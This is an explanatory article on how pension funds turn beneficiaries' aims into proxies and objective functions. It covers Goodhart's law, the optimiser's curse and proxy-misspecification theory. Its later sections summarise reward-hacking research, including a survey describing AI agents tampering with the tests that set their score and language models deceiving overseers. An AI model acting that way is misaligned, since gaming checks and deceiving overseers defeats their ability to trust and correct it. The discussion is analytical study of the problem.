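# Objective functions as proxies in institutional investing and automated trading

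## How an institution's aims become a number to maximise

Institutional investors are organisations that invest money for other people, such as pension funds, insurers, university endowments and sovereign wealth funds. A pension fund typically hires outside managers for part of its money, and those managers use software to choose holdings and place trades. The managers need written terms and a standard of success, and their software needs a formula, so someone has to turn a purpose, such as a secure income in old age, into a quantity that a person or a machine can try to increase.

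The goal is what the institution wants for its beneficiaries, the people it holds money for, whether or not it is written down. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Examples in finance include the Sharpe ratio, which compares return with volatility, and value-at-risk, which estimates the size of a bad loss. An objective function is the formula that an optimiser, usually a program, tries to maximise or minimise. A constraint is a limit that the solution must respect, whatever the effect on the objective.

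An imaginary pension fund has assets of 1,000 million and has promised pensions that fall due over several decades and are worth 1,100 million today. Its funding ratio, the assets divided by the value of the promises, is 0.91. The missing 100 million has to come from investment returns or higher contributions, or some members will receive less than the fund promised them.

### The chain of translation

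Six steps separate the members of such a fund from the market. The entries for the example fund are invented, but typical.

| Step | Who writes it | In the example fund | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' interests | Members and their representatives | A pension that arrives in full and keeps up with prices | Wishes that no survey asks about |
| Mission | The board | "Pay every pension at a stable contribution" | Disagreement between younger and older members |
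| Policy targets | The board, with actuaries and consultants | A long-term return and a mix of shares and bonds | The pensions themselves, if the targets cover only assets |
| Manager's mandate | Investment staff and consultants | Beat a share index by 1 point a year without straying far from it | Whatever the fund's other managers hold |
| Objective and constraints | The manager's analysts | Highest forecast return after a penalty for risk, with no holding above 5 per cent | Anything missing from the data |
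| Orders | Traders or trading algorithms | Buy 200,000 shares today, near the day's average price | The reason for wanting the shares |

The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), a very large public fund, publishes the papers in which it takes most of these steps. It starts from a duty in the state constitution, cited in its *Statement of Investment Policy* (2026), to invest solely to provide benefits, minimise employers' contributions and cover reasonable expenses. An investment committee sets the return and risk objectives, the benchmarks and the constraints, and delegates daily decisions to the chief executive, who delegates them to the chief investment officer. The policy that CalPERS staff proposed for the main fund in June 2026 nearly turns the duty into an objective function, requiring staff to "maximize the expected return of the portfolio, consistent with the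 risk tolerance" that the board has set.

The board expresses that tolerance by choosing a benchmark portfolio to judge results against and limiting departures from it. In CalPERS's *Asset Liability Management* (2025), staff recommended replacing eleven asset-class benchmarks with a single reference portfolio of 75 per cent shares and 25 per cent bonds, and limiting active risk to 400 basis points, or 4 percentage points. Investors usually measure active risk as tracking error, the standard deviation of the difference between a portfolio's return and its benchmark's. CalPERS's *Reference Portfolio Benchmark Transition* (2026) reports that the board has since approved the exact indexes, a customised FTSE index of world shares and a Bloomberg index of US Treasury bonds.

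One benchmark is easier to understand than eleven, and it lets the board see whether the staff's decisions added anything. But an active risk limit restricts only how far the fund can depart from the reference portfolio, not how far the reference portfolio can fall. Staff put the loss on the recommended mix in the 2007–09 financial crisis at 43 per cent. A loss of that size would leave the example fund with 570 million and, if the value of its promises stayed the same, a funding ratio of 0.52, even though its managers could have stayed within their limit throughout.

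An institution can easily start treating its benchmark as the goal. When CalPERS announced its 2025–26 return, in a statement reproduced in ACSS's *CalPERS Posts 14.8% Preliminary Investment Return for Fiscal Year 2025-26* (2026), it promised regular comparisons with the reference portfolio to ensure that it was "really delivering value for our members". Such comparisons are useful for judging whether active management beat a cheap alternative, but they don't show whether the fund will have the money to pay a member who retires in 2050. An institution can also leave out an aim by oversight. The second reading of CalPERS's *Total Fund Policy Review* (2026) records that staff added pension sustainability to the strategic objectives only after the committee had commented on a first draft.

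Boards have less control over this than their formal position suggests. *Asymmetric autonomy* (Golka and van der Zwan, 2025) draws on 27 interviews with people along the Dutch pension chain, from member representatives to asset managers. Dutch boards must by law consider what members prefer, but members know little about investment and are at some distance from the fund, so boards keep a good deal of discretion. Boards have less discretion with the firms they hire, which set benchmarks for particular asset classes and carry out the asset-liability studies on which boards base their allocation. The firms' influence depends on the fund's size, its financial expertise and how much work it outsources. The interviews cover one country and the researchers found many of their subjects by referral, so they are better evidence of how influence works than of how common each pattern is.

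Further down, the objective becomes an actual formula. A common version is:

maximise: forecast return − (λ/2) × variance

Variance measures how widely the return is likely to swing, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily those swings count. Whoever picks λ decides how much risk to accept for a little more return. This judgement affects the members' lives, yet an analyst separated from them by three contracts may make it without ever having seen the funding ratio.

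### Why nobody can maximise the goal directly

A fund cannot avoid these omissions by giving its manager the goal itself, partly because it has no single goal. CalPERS's constitutional duty contains a conflict, because higher contributions would make benefits safer but the fund has to keep contributions low. Golka and van der Zwan note that members' preferences can differ with age, education and gender. There is also disagreement about whose interests count. Under the usual legal doctrine, managers must serve only the economic interest of pension beneficiaries. The article behind ECGI's *The singular role of public pension funds in corporate governance* rejects that view and treats public funds as public bodies that should invest according to public values.

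The goal is also distant. A member aged 30 will find out in about forty years whether the fund delivered what it promised, but the board has to decide this year whether to keep a manager. Nobody can ever observe directly whether the fund is safe, because that depends on all the futures that might happen, and only one will. A fund that took reckless risks and got lucky can have the same accounts as a prudent one.

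*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the problem in general terms. In its model, a "regulator", meaning anyone who steers a system, has a true goal G that assigns a value to every state of the world. The regulator knows too little to act on G, so it acts on a metric M, for instance by accepting only states in which M exceeds some threshold. A pension board that shortlists managers with returns above a cut-off is a regulator in this sense. The board cannot avoid proxies, because it has to choose managers using something it can observe.

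### Three sources of failure

A fund can hit its targets and still fail its members because of a flaw in the objective, errors in the numbers that went into it, or the interests of the people pursuing it.

A specification error is a fault in the objective itself, so it would remain even with perfect data. Suppose the example fund tells its managers to maximise the return on assets. In one year the assets gain 5 per cent, while falling interest rates raise the value of the promised pensions by 10 per cent. The assets are now worth 1,050 million and the promised pensions 1,210 million, so the funding ratio has fallen from 0.91 to 0.87. The pensions are less secure, even though the managers did what the fund asked and every figure was right.

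Estimation error is a fault in the inputs, which more or better data would reduce. The forecasts that CalPERS collected give an idea of its size. For the 75/25 portfolio, the median expected return was 6.9 per cent a year, but the forecasts ranged from 5.0 to 8.3 per cent. Over twenty years, 1,000 million would grow to about 2,650 million at the lowest rate and 4,930 million at the highest, before any pensions are paid. The medians for the three portfolios on offer lay between 6.8 and 7.0 per cent. An optimiser that ranked them on expected return alone would be relying on a gap of 0.2 points, when forecasts for the 75/25 portfolio differed by more than 3 points.

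The remaining source is the interests of whoever pursues the target. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party acts for another but wants something different. Willis Towers Watson's *Managing conflicts of interest when delegating investment management* (2019) describes several layers of this problem in pensions, and gives the example of a fund that invests to meet long-term liabilities through a manager whose pay depends on short-term performance. Neither better data nor a better statement of the fund's aims would fix this while the pay stays the same. The problem can also arise without anyone behaving badly. Researchers at Warwick Business School interviewed trustees, lawyers and asset managers, among others, and concluded that intermediaries dilute any one client's mandate. A portfolio manager with twenty pension funds as clients has little reason to rebuild a strategy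 for the smallest of them.

These faults need different remedies, and the usual response to a bad result, buying more data or a better model, addresses only one of them. The faults also make one another worse. A contract that pays for one-year returns is a specification error by the fund, and it allows the manager to put their own interests ahead of the fund's.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the general problem came out of British monetary policy. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England as an economist in 1968, and the Bank asked him to find out whether incomes and interest rates could be used to predict how much money people would want to hold. The results, published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relationship. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used them as one argument for ending the direct controls on bank credit that Britain had kept more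 or less continuously since 1939. If people reliably held less money when interest rates rose, the Bank could manage the amount of money through interest rates, without directly controlling bank credit. The authorities adopted the new system in 1971.

Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, even though rates reached 13 per cent in the autumn of 1973. Critics blamed lax policy, while Goodhart attributed much of the growth to the reform, which had encouraged banks to compete for deposits. Banks came to offer such good rates that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing from a bank and redepositing the money. Narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, continued to behave as the old estimates predicted. Goodhart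 noticed something similar abroad. Estimates of money demand went wrong in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, but the worst breakdown was almost always in the central bank's preferred indicator. This is the most persuasive part of the story, because general turmoil would not explain why the preferred measure was hit hardest, although the pattern comes from only a few turbulent years.

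Goodhart put the observation in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, identifies that paper as the law's first appearance. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement* article on him quotes the wording as "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." When he restated the law in 1997, he left out "tend to" and confined it to governments. The original wording is more careful, and it is broad enough to apply to a pension fund.

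Central banks went on to adopt monetary targets anyway. Argy, Brennan and Stevens reviewed countries that did so from about 1975 and found that most later changed the measure they targeted and that two gave up targets altogether.

The best-known version is more recent. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the audit of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was building on a similar line by Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accounting. Goodhart's version is about a relationship between variables, such as the link between a share's past price pattern and its later return, which may vanish once enough investors trade on it, whereas Strathern's is about a measure as evidence of quality, such as a track record as evidence of a manager's skill. She also drops Goodhart's "tend to", which makes her rule too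 strong, because many targets do some good before anyone pushes them too far.

### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

Neither wording explains why the breakdown happens. Manheim and Garrabrant, building on an earlier discussion by Garrabrant, distinguish four mechanisms that can cause it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The example fund's decision to hire whichever manager on a list has the highest past return can illustrate all four.

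*Regressional* failure comes from noise. In the simplest model, the metric equals the goal plus a random error, so selecting the highest score also selects for large errors. The top-ranked manager is probably good and almost certainly lucky, and the luck will not carry over. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, describes it as seemingly the easiest variant to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can discount a high score in advance. Both can be right, because a fund can learn to expect less from its top manager and still be unable to tell which of the top ten is the best.

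*Extremal* failure occurs when selection pushes the metric into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. That relationship may have been a simplification that held only for ordinary values, or the world may work differently at the extremes. Among average managers, a higher return may well indicate more skill, but the highest returns belong to people who borrowed heavily and made one large bet.

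In the *causal* variant, the regulator's own action changes the relationship, which can happen even when the regulator understood everything correctly beforehand. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind farm so large that it alters the wind speeds that justified building it. Similarly, a manager who earned high returns on the shares of small companies may be unable to repeat them with the fund's extra 200 million, because orders of that size push up the prices of those shares. If Goodhart's explanation is right, the British episode is another example, because the reform that relied on the money relationship also changed how banks behaved.

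*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Similarly, a manager who knows that funds hire on past returns can sell other investors insurance against a market crash. The premiums raise the manager's returns in each year without a crash, and the loss comes after the fund has hired the manager.

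The categories often occur together. The top-ranked manager may be lucky, heavily indebted, too small to handle the fund's money and exposed to a crash all at once. The categories also don't determine how much damage to expect. Pushing a proxy too far may only waste effort, or it may leave the institution further from its goal than before. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between proxy and goal occur.

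## Why maximising a proxy can fail the goal

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive that result from a simple model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error:

M = G + ξ

As before, G is the goal and M is the metric. Here G is the true value of a single option, M is its observed score, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the gap between them. The institution chooses the option with the highest M.

### Ordinary noise

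Suppose the example pension fund ranks 1,000 managers by past return. Their true skill follows a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point a year, and luck adds an independent error of the same size. Variances of independent quantities add, so past returns have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top manager's past return should beat the average by about 4.6 points a year.

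Only part of that is skill. For normal variables with an average of zero, the expected goal at a score of m is:

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so about 2.3 of the 4.6 points are skill and the rest is luck. A board that counts on 4.6 points will probably get half of that, but it will still have a manager 2.3 points better than average. A board that could see skill directly would have gained only 3.2 points. A wider search raises both the chosen manager's score and their skill.

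| Managers compared | Winner's score | Winner's expected skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

In this model, searching harder never hurts the fund on average, but using a noisier measure does, and the fund can't see this from the winning score. If luck had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 1, the top-scoring of 1,000 managers would have a record of about 7.2 points, of which only 1.4 would be skill.

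The score also becomes less useful for comparing the top-scoring managers. In the example, score and skill have a correlation of 0.71 across all managers but only about 0.30 within the top 1 per cent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that, with normally distributed errors, this correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter. They call the result a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

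The option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate. Decision analysts call this shortfall the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It occurs even when the estimates are unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favours options that were overestimated. In the paper's simplest example, three options are each worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, but the chosen option is still worth zero.

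The optimiser's curse weakens as the real differences between options grow, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In their 2007 correction, the expected disappointment is 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, up from 0.22 in the original article. At that spacing the decision maker still picks the best option 73 per cent of the time, even though the forecast for the chosen option is too high on average.

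Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards what was plausible beforehand, and pulls noisier estimates further. If all the estimates are equally noisy, this lowers the forecasts without changing their ranking. Otherwise it can change the decision. For example, if skill has a variance of 1, a manager whose record is 4 points above average with an error variance of 3 has an expected skill 1 point above average. A manager whose record is 3 points above average with an error variance of 0.5 has an expected skill 2 points above average, so the fund should hire the second manager despite the lower record. The fund also needs to know how much skill varies, which a hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate from the whole group of managers. A statistician writing in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) recalls using this approach in a paper that overlapped with Smith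 and Winkler's and appeared a year later.

### Errors that are occasionally enormous

Normally distributed errors are rarely more than a few times their usual size, while heavy-tailed errors are usually small but very occasionally gigantic. One lucky bet with borrowed money can distort a manager's record in this way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite research suggesting that trading often produces heavy-tailed market fluctuations.

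The table shows why the tail matters. It gives how many times more likely a good option, with a true value of 1, is to produce a given score than a poor one, with a true value of 0. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the power-law error becomes rarer in proportion to its size raised to the power 3.5.

| Score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
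|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | more than 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 1.04 |

If the error in a score is normally distributed, a higher score is always stronger evidence that the option is good. If the error is exponential, the evidence eventually stops getting stronger. If the error follows a power law, the evidence eventually weakens towards nothing, because a score of 100 requires an error of 99 for an option worth 1 and an error of 100 for an option worth 0, and errors of those two sizes are almost equally rare.

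El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, which averages 0.5 without selection. If the proxy's error follows an exponential distribution, stricter selection raises the expected goal to a plateau and then has no further effect. If the error follows a power law, the expected goal first rises, because a moderate cut-off removes the poor options. Once the cut-off is too high for even a good option to reach with an ordinary error, only options with extremely large errors pass. The expected goal then falls back to 0.5, so an institution that selected this strictly would do no better than one that chose at random.

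In this model, selecting by the proxy can do worse than selecting at random only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance for every option, but a heavier tail for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Something similar could happen to a fund if the most dangerous strategies were also the most likely to produce spectacular records.

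Maximising a measure can fail the goal even when the two are highly correlated. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a content recommender, the measure underestimated how quickly users became addicted, yet its correlation with the goal was 0.8. Of 100,000 settings, the one that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available scored 56,539. But a heavy-tailed error may cause harm only under strong selection, or not at all. If the goal has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, the measure works very well even at the extremes. In one example where both had heavy tails and the error's was heavier, the harm began only when selection kept about one option in four million.

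### What the objective leaves out

An institution that omits part of its goal from the objective makes a different kind of error, because the gap then grows as a direct result of the optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who asks a machine to improve the world but can describe only some of what matters. They assume that:

- the world has L attributes, and the person's utility rises with each of them;
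- a shared constraint, such as a budget, limits how much of everything is possible at once;
- each attribute has a lowest possible value;
- the proxy covers fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it covers;
- the machine keeps going until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

Their first theorem shows that if this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. A pension fund illustrates the proof. The fund needs both return and cash ready to pay pensions, but the mandate mentions only return. Suppose the manager claims to have maximised expected return but still holds 50 million more in cash than the rules require. Moving 1 million of it into shares would raise the expected return, so the portfolio was not the maximum. The same argument applies to each further million until cash reaches the required minimum. The manager cuts cash only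 because it takes up part of a budget that could buy more return.

That outcome may be acceptable if the fund needs little cash. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the two conditions under which utility becomes arbitrarily low. The first is compactness, which here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when utility and cost are both sums over the separate attributes, costs don't become negligible, and each attribute becomes less valuable relative to its cost as there is more of it. The second condition is that at least one attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough.

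"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates this with a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but give it an objective that includes only revenue and engagement. As the recommender optimises that objective, overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

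*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, examines how much the theorem proves, using an example with two attributes, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero. True utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. Maximising x raises it to about 4.25 and reduces y to 0. If both attributes started at 3, utility falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if both started at 2, it rises from 4 to about 4.25. The loss is limited because y cannot fall below zero. If y could fall to −100, the optimiser would give up those 100 units of y to raise x by a further 0.07, to about 4.32, and utility would drop to about −96.

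Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail in such a world too. He proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. A pension board can apply this test by asking whether the mandate omits anything that would leave the fund worse off than it is now if it fell as low as the rules permit, whatever return the fund could achieve. Neth's results, like the theorem, concern only the long run, so the board can't use them to predict how soon the harm would start.

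Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the designer can avoid the loss by holding constant the attributes the proxy omits, or by revising the proxy often enough as circumstances change. Neth replies that both remedies require knowing a lot about attributes that people left out because they could not measure them.

### When a proxy is safe to increase

Some proxies might be incomplete and still never mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect. Two reward functions are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies:

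J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy improves the proxy but worsens performance on the goal. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable with respect to that goal.

In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. A proxy can safely omit rooms here as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room it counts.

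The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with a probability of 0.6, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom with a probability of 0.5. The proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, so it scores the first policy 0.6 and the second 0.5. The true objective counts all three rooms and scores them 0.6 and 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all randomised policies are available, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance. Portfolio weights behave much like these probabilities. When an investor can freely mix three or more assets, two objectives that are weighted sums of the holdings will disagree about some pair of portfolios unless they are effectively the same objective.

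Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is conservative. A proxy is hackable if it and the true objective rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the loss is trivial and no realistic search would move between those two policies. They also prove that any finite set of policies has at least one unhackable pair of rewards that is neither trivial nor equivalent. Restricting a manager to a few approved portfolios might therefore make an incomplete proxy safe, although someone would have to check the proxy against those portfolios.

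### The case that proxies usually do little harm

Wentworth's *Constructing Goodhart* argues that it is surprisingly hard to build a model in which optimising a nearly correct proxy is worse than not optimising at all. Adding unrelated noise of roughly constant size is not enough, as the example of the 1,000 managers shows. Wentworth uses the old story of a Soviet factory that was judged by the number of nails it made and turned out huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Using the number of nails to decide how many machines to install causes no trouble, because extra machines affect only the number, but using it to choose the mould does, because a smaller mould yields more nails by making each one smaller. Even then, a factory that started with a ridiculously large mould would make more nails, and more useful ones, by shrinking it.

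Wentworth argues that maximising a proxy does harm only when there is a trade-off and the easy improvements are already gone. Economists call this starting point Pareto-optimal: nobody can improve one thing without worsening another. He expects most real organisations to be near such a point, since people rarely argue about improvements that have no downside. This is plausible but unmeasured. A pension fund paying needlessly high fees can pursue a higher net return quite safely at first, while an efficient fund has to give up something else much sooner.

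A budget model shows how small the damage from a wrong objective can be. A fund divides its money between several purposes, spending a share f on each, and its utility is the sum of w × ln(f), where the weights w reflect how much each purpose matters and add up to 1. The logarithm means that each extra unit of spending on a purpose adds less than the one before. The best plan sets each share equal to its weight. If the fund uses guessed weights v instead, its loss is:

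Loss = Σ w × ln(w / v)

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the true weights from the guessed ones. When two purposes deserve equal weights, guessing 0.6 and 0.4 gives a loss of 0.02, equivalent to losing 2 per cent of the budget. Guessing 0.99 and 0.01 gives a loss of 1.6, equivalent to losing 80 per cent. If the fund gives one purpose no weight, it spends nothing on it and the loss is infinite, although this last result depends on the logarithm, which treats spending nothing on a purpose as infinitely bad.

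However, small mistakes in an objective can have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that acts over many periods and can either pursue a final goal or stay in a state that is useful only as a means to it. The proxy is correct except that it gives a twentieth of the final reward for each period spent in the intermediate state. Suppose that reaching the goal earns a reward of 100 but is followed by 1,000 periods with nothing further to gain. The average reward is then about 0.1 a period, whereas staying put earns 5, so an agent that maximises the proxy never pursues the goal. Similarly, a fund that scored points every year for holding a large reserve might never spend it on pensions. In the 2025 model, a small error accumulates until a completely different plan looks best, whereas in the budget model a slightly wrong weight shifts spending only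 slightly.

These models reach different conclusions largely because they start from different conditions.

| Condition | Loss tends to be mild | Loss can be severe |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the measure | Rarely very large, and unrelated to the goal | Occasionally enormous, especially for the worst options |
| Starting point | Plenty of waste left to remove | Any gain must come at the expense of something else |
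| Omitted attribute | A floor protects it, or little depends on it | It can fall a long way, and matters more as it runs out |
| Mistake in the weights | Slightly wrong, so the decision changes slightly | Almost no weight on something essential, or a small false reward the agent can collect repeatedly |

A board can learn something about the last three conditions from its mandates and portfolio. It is harder to tell whether the error has a heavy tail, because a short record may contain none of the rare events that would reveal one.

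### More capable optimisers

If a proxy is flawed, a better optimiser may find the flaw sooner. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true reward. In their main comparison, they varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

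The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell abruptly when the larger agents switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic task, the true aim was a short average commute, but the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let cars merge onto a busy highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the merging cars altogether, so average speed rose while the people in those cars waited. The smaller networks' behaviour would have given little warning of this, and the proxy and the true reward were strongly positively correlated in most of the cases.

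The nine cases fit the budget model fairly well. Four of the proxies included the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights, and with larger networks the true reward fell in only one of those. It fell in four of the other five, which left out a consideration, substituted a different quantity or monitored only part of the system. The researchers designed this small sample of faults themselves, so it cannot show how often real objectives fail. Training length also mattered in Riverraid. Under one wrongly weighted proxy, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did. Under another proxy for the same game, larger networks scored higher on both the proxy and the true reward.

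*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work extending these ideas to large language models and proposes the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, training compresses complex human aims into a single score, so very different behaviours can earn the same reward. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument might both receive full marks, and strong optimisation favours whichever is easier to produce. The survey also covers two possibilities that the earlier models in this section leave out. The system that assigns the scores may change along with the agent, so that their shared blind spots persist, and a capable agent may interfere with the tests or records that determine its score. The survey also cites evidence that language models trained on apparently harmless shortcuts can go on to deceive their overseers in other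 tasks.

The hypothesis usefully organises findings from many separate experiments, but it doesn't test them. Wang and colleagues go too far when they call reward hacking the "inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". A fund that ranks managers by a noisy return is optimising with very limited information, but if the noise is normal and independent of skill, the fund still gains by choosing the top-ranked manager.

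## Stating what the beneficiaries need

A board writes the top-level objective first, and anything the board leaves out will be missing from every mandate below it. Pension boards mostly choose among four kinds of objective.

| Objective | What the fund tries to do | What it captures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed return target | Earn, say, 7 per cent a year | The growth that the contribution plan relies on | The risk needed to get there |
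| Asset-only | Maximise return on assets after a penalty for risk | Growth and swings in the assets | The pensions |
| Funding ratio | Raise assets relative to pensions, after a penalty for swings in the ratio | Assets and pensions together | Who pays for a shortfall, and whether cash is at hand |
| Expected utility | Maximise the average value to members of the incomes they end up with | Who gains, who loses and how much it matters to them | Whatever the model of members' lives leaves out |

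A return target is easy to explain and check. CalPERS's 2026 investment policy sets a long-run return target at least equal to the rate its actuaries assume, alongside requirements on risk, diversification and liquidity. On its own, a return target requires a fund to take more risk when expected returns fall. Suppose a fund needs 7 per cent, bonds yield 5 per cent and shares are expected to return 9 per cent. The fund can meet its target with half its money in shares and half in bonds. If both returns fall by 1.5 percentage points, it needs 87.5 per cent in shares, even though nothing about its members has changed.

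An asset-only objective includes only the risk to the assets. In the example fund, the assets have a duration of 6 and the pensions 18. Duration is roughly the percentage by which a value rises when interest rates fall by one percentage point, or falls when they rise by one. Pensions have a long duration because the fund will pay many of them decades from now.

| Millions | Today | Rates fall one point | Rates rise one point |
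|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 1,060 | 940 |
| Pensions | 1,100 | 1,298 | 902 |
| Shortfall | 100 | 238 | none (surplus of 38) |
| Funding ratio | 0.91 | 0.82 | 1.04 |

An asset-only objective records the fall in rates as a gain of 60 million, even though the shortfall more than doubles, and the rise in rates as a loss of 60 million, even though the fund then has more than enough to pay everyone.

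The same thing happens to real funds. Inkmann, Shi and Blake give the example of General Motors. In 2002, when share prices and interest rates both fell, its pension assets fell to $60.9 billion while its pension obligation rose to $80.1 billion. The effect also occurs in well-funded schemes. The Pension Protection Fund (PPF), which compensates members when a British employer fails, tracks several thousand private schemes. The PPF (2026) reported that in October 2026 bond yields fell slightly and the schemes' assets rose by 0.9 per cent, but their liabilities rose by 1.9 per cent, so their combined surplus shrank from £280.7 billion to £275.4 billion.

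A funding-ratio objective changes which assets count as safe. Lustig and Page, in *Bridging theory and practice*, define risk as the chance of not achieving one's goals. By that definition, cash is risky for a pension fund because its value doesn't change when the value of the pensions does. Long-dated bonds are safer because their value moves with that of the pensions. The board must also decide whether to protect the funding ratio or the size of the shortfall. If rates fell by one point, assets with a duration of 18 would keep the example fund's ratio at 0.91, but its shortfall would grow from 100 million to 118 million. Keeping the shortfall at 100 million would take a duration of 19.8, because the fund's assets are worth less than the pensions it owes.

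The average funding ratio can still mislead. Suppose one strategy is certain to produce a ratio of 0.98, while another gives an equal chance of 1.30 or 0.75. The risky strategy has the higher average, 1.025. But a fund that promised a member 100 a month won't pay 130 when its ratio is 1.30. If nobody makes up a shortfall and the fund cuts pensions in proportion, the member gets 98 under the safe strategy and an average of 87.5 under the risky one.

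An expected-utility objective handles this case directly:

maximise: E[ Σ aᵢ × u(cᵢ) ]

Here cᵢ is the income of member i after contributions, u measures the value of that income, with each extra unit adding less, and aᵢ is the weight given to that member. This objective comes closest to the goal, but nobody can observe u, and choosing the weights means deciding between younger and older members. The model also needs a rule for who pays for a shortfall. If the employer always does, the member above receives 100 either way, and the risk falls on the employer's contributions. Inkmann and colleagues simplify the problem by asking how much extra return a representative member would demand for bearing funding risk, which leaves out the disagreements between members.

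### Discount rates that depend on the portfolio

A funding-ratio objective also gives a fund a reason to lower the reported value of its pensions. Actuaries value a future pension by working out how much money today would grow into it at an assumed rate, the discount rate. A payment of 100 due in 20 years counts as 42 at a rate of 4.4 per cent, but only 24 at 7.5 per cent. If the example fund raised its discount rate by half a percentage point, the reported value of its pensions would drop by about 9 per cent, from 1,100 to 1,001 million, and its shortfall would almost disappear without any new contributions.

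The Governmental Accounting Standards Board let public pension funds in the United States base their discount rate on the return they expected from their assets, so a fund that moved money from bonds to shares could justify a higher rate and report smaller liabilities. Company funds in the United States, and public and private funds in Canada and Europe, generally had to use rates that didn't depend on what they held. In 2012 the board narrowed its rule, requiring a municipal bond rate for promised benefits that the fund's projected assets would not cover.

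Andonov, Bauer and Cremers (2017), in *Pension Fund Asset Allocation and Liability Discount Rates*, concluded that American public funds acted on this incentive. The 2016 version of the paper uses data on more than 850 funds between 1990 and 2012. A fund with more pensioners would normally take less risk, because its payments are due sooner and are more certain. Outside the American public sector, a 10 per cent rise in the share of retired members was associated with a 1.67 per cent lower allocation to risky assets. Among American public funds, the same rise was associated with a 5.93 per cent higher allocation and a discount rate 0.75 percentage points higher.

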